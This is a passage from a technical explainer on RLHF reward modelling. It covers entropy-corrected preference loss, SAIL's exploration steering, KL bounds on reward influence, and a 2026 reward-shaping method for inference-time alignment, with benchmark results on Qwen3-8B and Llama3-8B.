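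A developer could instead remove only the harmful part of the incentive by subtracting the entropy $H(P^*)$ from each pair's loss. A perfect reward model would then have a loss of zero, the lowest possible, so the full gradient would not change it. The entropy is unknown, but if the developer uses squared error instead of the logarithmic loss, two independent verdicts on each pair are enough to estimate the unavoidable error to subtract, which is half the rate at which the verdicts disagree. Two judges would disagree on 9.5% of the easy pairs above and 48% of the hard ones.

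This remedy requires extra labels, and the remaining loss still falls when the agent avoids trajectories that the reward model scores inaccurately, as in the earlier two-action example. Avoiding them may be sensible caution in an unfamiliar situation, but it can also hide an error that new comparisons would have corrected.

### Does the steering help exploration?

Ding and colleagues argue that SAIL's response term makes exploration efficient by encouraging diverse responses. This is partly true, because the reward model learns nothing from a pair of identical responses.

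However, the term favours diversity even when more diversity makes the agent worse. In the earlier SAIL example with actions A and B, suppose the judge prefers A 95% of the time instead of 80%. With the true reward, the agent takes A 95% of the time and the average loss is 0.646. Following the full gradient lowers the loss to 0.561, but the agent then takes B, the worse action, 24% of the time instead of 5%.

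The steering isn't ideal for collecting information either. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the information that one comparison gives about the gap between two scores is $P(1-P)$, where $P$ is the probability of the verdict. This is 0.24 for a 60% preference and 0.0475 for a 95% preference, so the harder comparison is about five times as informative, but the response term favours the easier one. A developer who wants useful comparisons could choose them with a separate exploration policy, without changing the reward that trains the final agent.

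### Limiting how far the reward can steer

A KL penalty and a bound on the reward together limit the effect of any steering, good or bad. If every trajectory's score lies between 0 and $B$, the optimal policy makes each trajectory at most $e^{B/\beta}$ times as likely as it is under the reference policy. The optimal policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is therefore at most $B/\beta$. In the travel example, with $\beta = 1$ and the bonus limited to 1, at most 73% of sessions would open with prices.

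If the bound applies to each step's score, the limit on the divergence loosens as the number of turns grows. Twenty step scores between 0 and $B$ can add up to $20B$, which raises the limit to $20B/\beta$. To keep the same limit on the whole trajectory, the developer has to bound the total score or lower the bound on each step. However, a tighter limit makes the reward model less able to correct bad behavior in the reference policy.

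### Choosing a reward for its effect on users

An outer objective that measures outcomes does not include the preference loss, so it gives no credit for easy verdicts. The response term may still make the reward inaccurate if that improves the outcome. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies this as a Stackelberg game in which the reward provider leads, choosing a reward between 0 and $B$ to maximise the user's average utility, and a KL-penalised language model follows.

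Suppose a model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2, and $\beta = 1$. Using these values as the reward raises the share of neutral answers to 23%, for an average utility of 1.23. Using rewards of 0 and 3 instead raises the share to 69% and the average utility to 1.69.

If we read both rewards as Bradley-Terry scores and assume the judge shares the user's true values, the exaggerated reward predicts preferences worse. It gives the neutral answer a 95% chance of winning a comparison, when the true chance is 73%, and its preference loss is 0.86, compared with 0.58 for the accurate reward. Choosing a reward by its fit would therefore favour the accurate one, even though the exaggerated one is better for the user's utility.

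The best reward in this game has a simple form. Let $u(y)$ be the user's utility for a response $y$, and let $U$ be the average utility under the optimal policy $\pi^*_r$ for the reward $r$. Differentiating the formula for that policy gives

$$\frac{\partial U}{\partial r(y)} = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\pi^*_r(y)\,\big(u(y) - U\big).$$

Raising the score of a response helps the user if the response is better than average and harms the user if it is worse. The best reward is therefore $B$ for every response whose utility is above a threshold and 0 for every response below it, where the threshold equals the average utility that this reward produces. Wang and colleagues estimate the threshold for each prompt from ten responses by the original model, and replace the jump with a smooth curve. Their method does not require a Hessian or retraining.

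They tested the method with two ways of steering a fixed model as it generates text. ARGS adjusts each token's probability using the reward model, and controlled decoding uses a separate network that predicts the final reward. The prompts came from HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, and SHP, a collection of Reddit questions. The last column shows how often GPT-4 rated the response under the shaped reward at least as good as the response under the usual reward.

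| Model, prompts and method | No steering | Usual reward | Shaped reward | Win or tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, HH-RLHF, ARGS | 2.76 | 3.23 | 3.33 | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, HH-RLHF, controlled decoding | 2.76 | 3.09 | 3.23 | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, SHP, ARGS | 2.95 | 3.26 | 3.40 | 75.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, SHP, controlled decoding | 2.95 | 3.10 | 3.37 | 64.0% |
| Llama3-8B, HH-RLHF, ARGS | −0.24 | 1.87 | 2.04 | 59.3% |
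| Llama3-8B, SHP, ARGS | 1.62 | 2.97 | 3.29 | 66.7% |

The shaped reward did better in all six settings, though the gains are modest. The scores in the middle columns come from the same reward model that guided the responses, so the GPT-4 comparison is more independent evidence. But the GPT-4 rate counts ties as successes, so it can exceed 50% even if neither method is better, and the paper's main results do not separate wins from ties.

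It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the shape of the reward and how much from a stronger push away from the original model. With only two possible responses, rewards of 0 and 3 have exactly the same effect as the user's true values with a KL penalty one third as strong. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method amounts roughly to choosing a different KL penalty for each prompt. However, they had already tuned the overall penalty for the usual reward, and in a further test with Qwen3-8B on SHP, their threshold beat a simpler one set at the original model's average score (3.40 against 3.30 with ARGS, and 3.37 against 3.18 with controlled decoding). This suggests that the threshold itself helps. They tested it only on single responses from fixed models and left training with it to future work.
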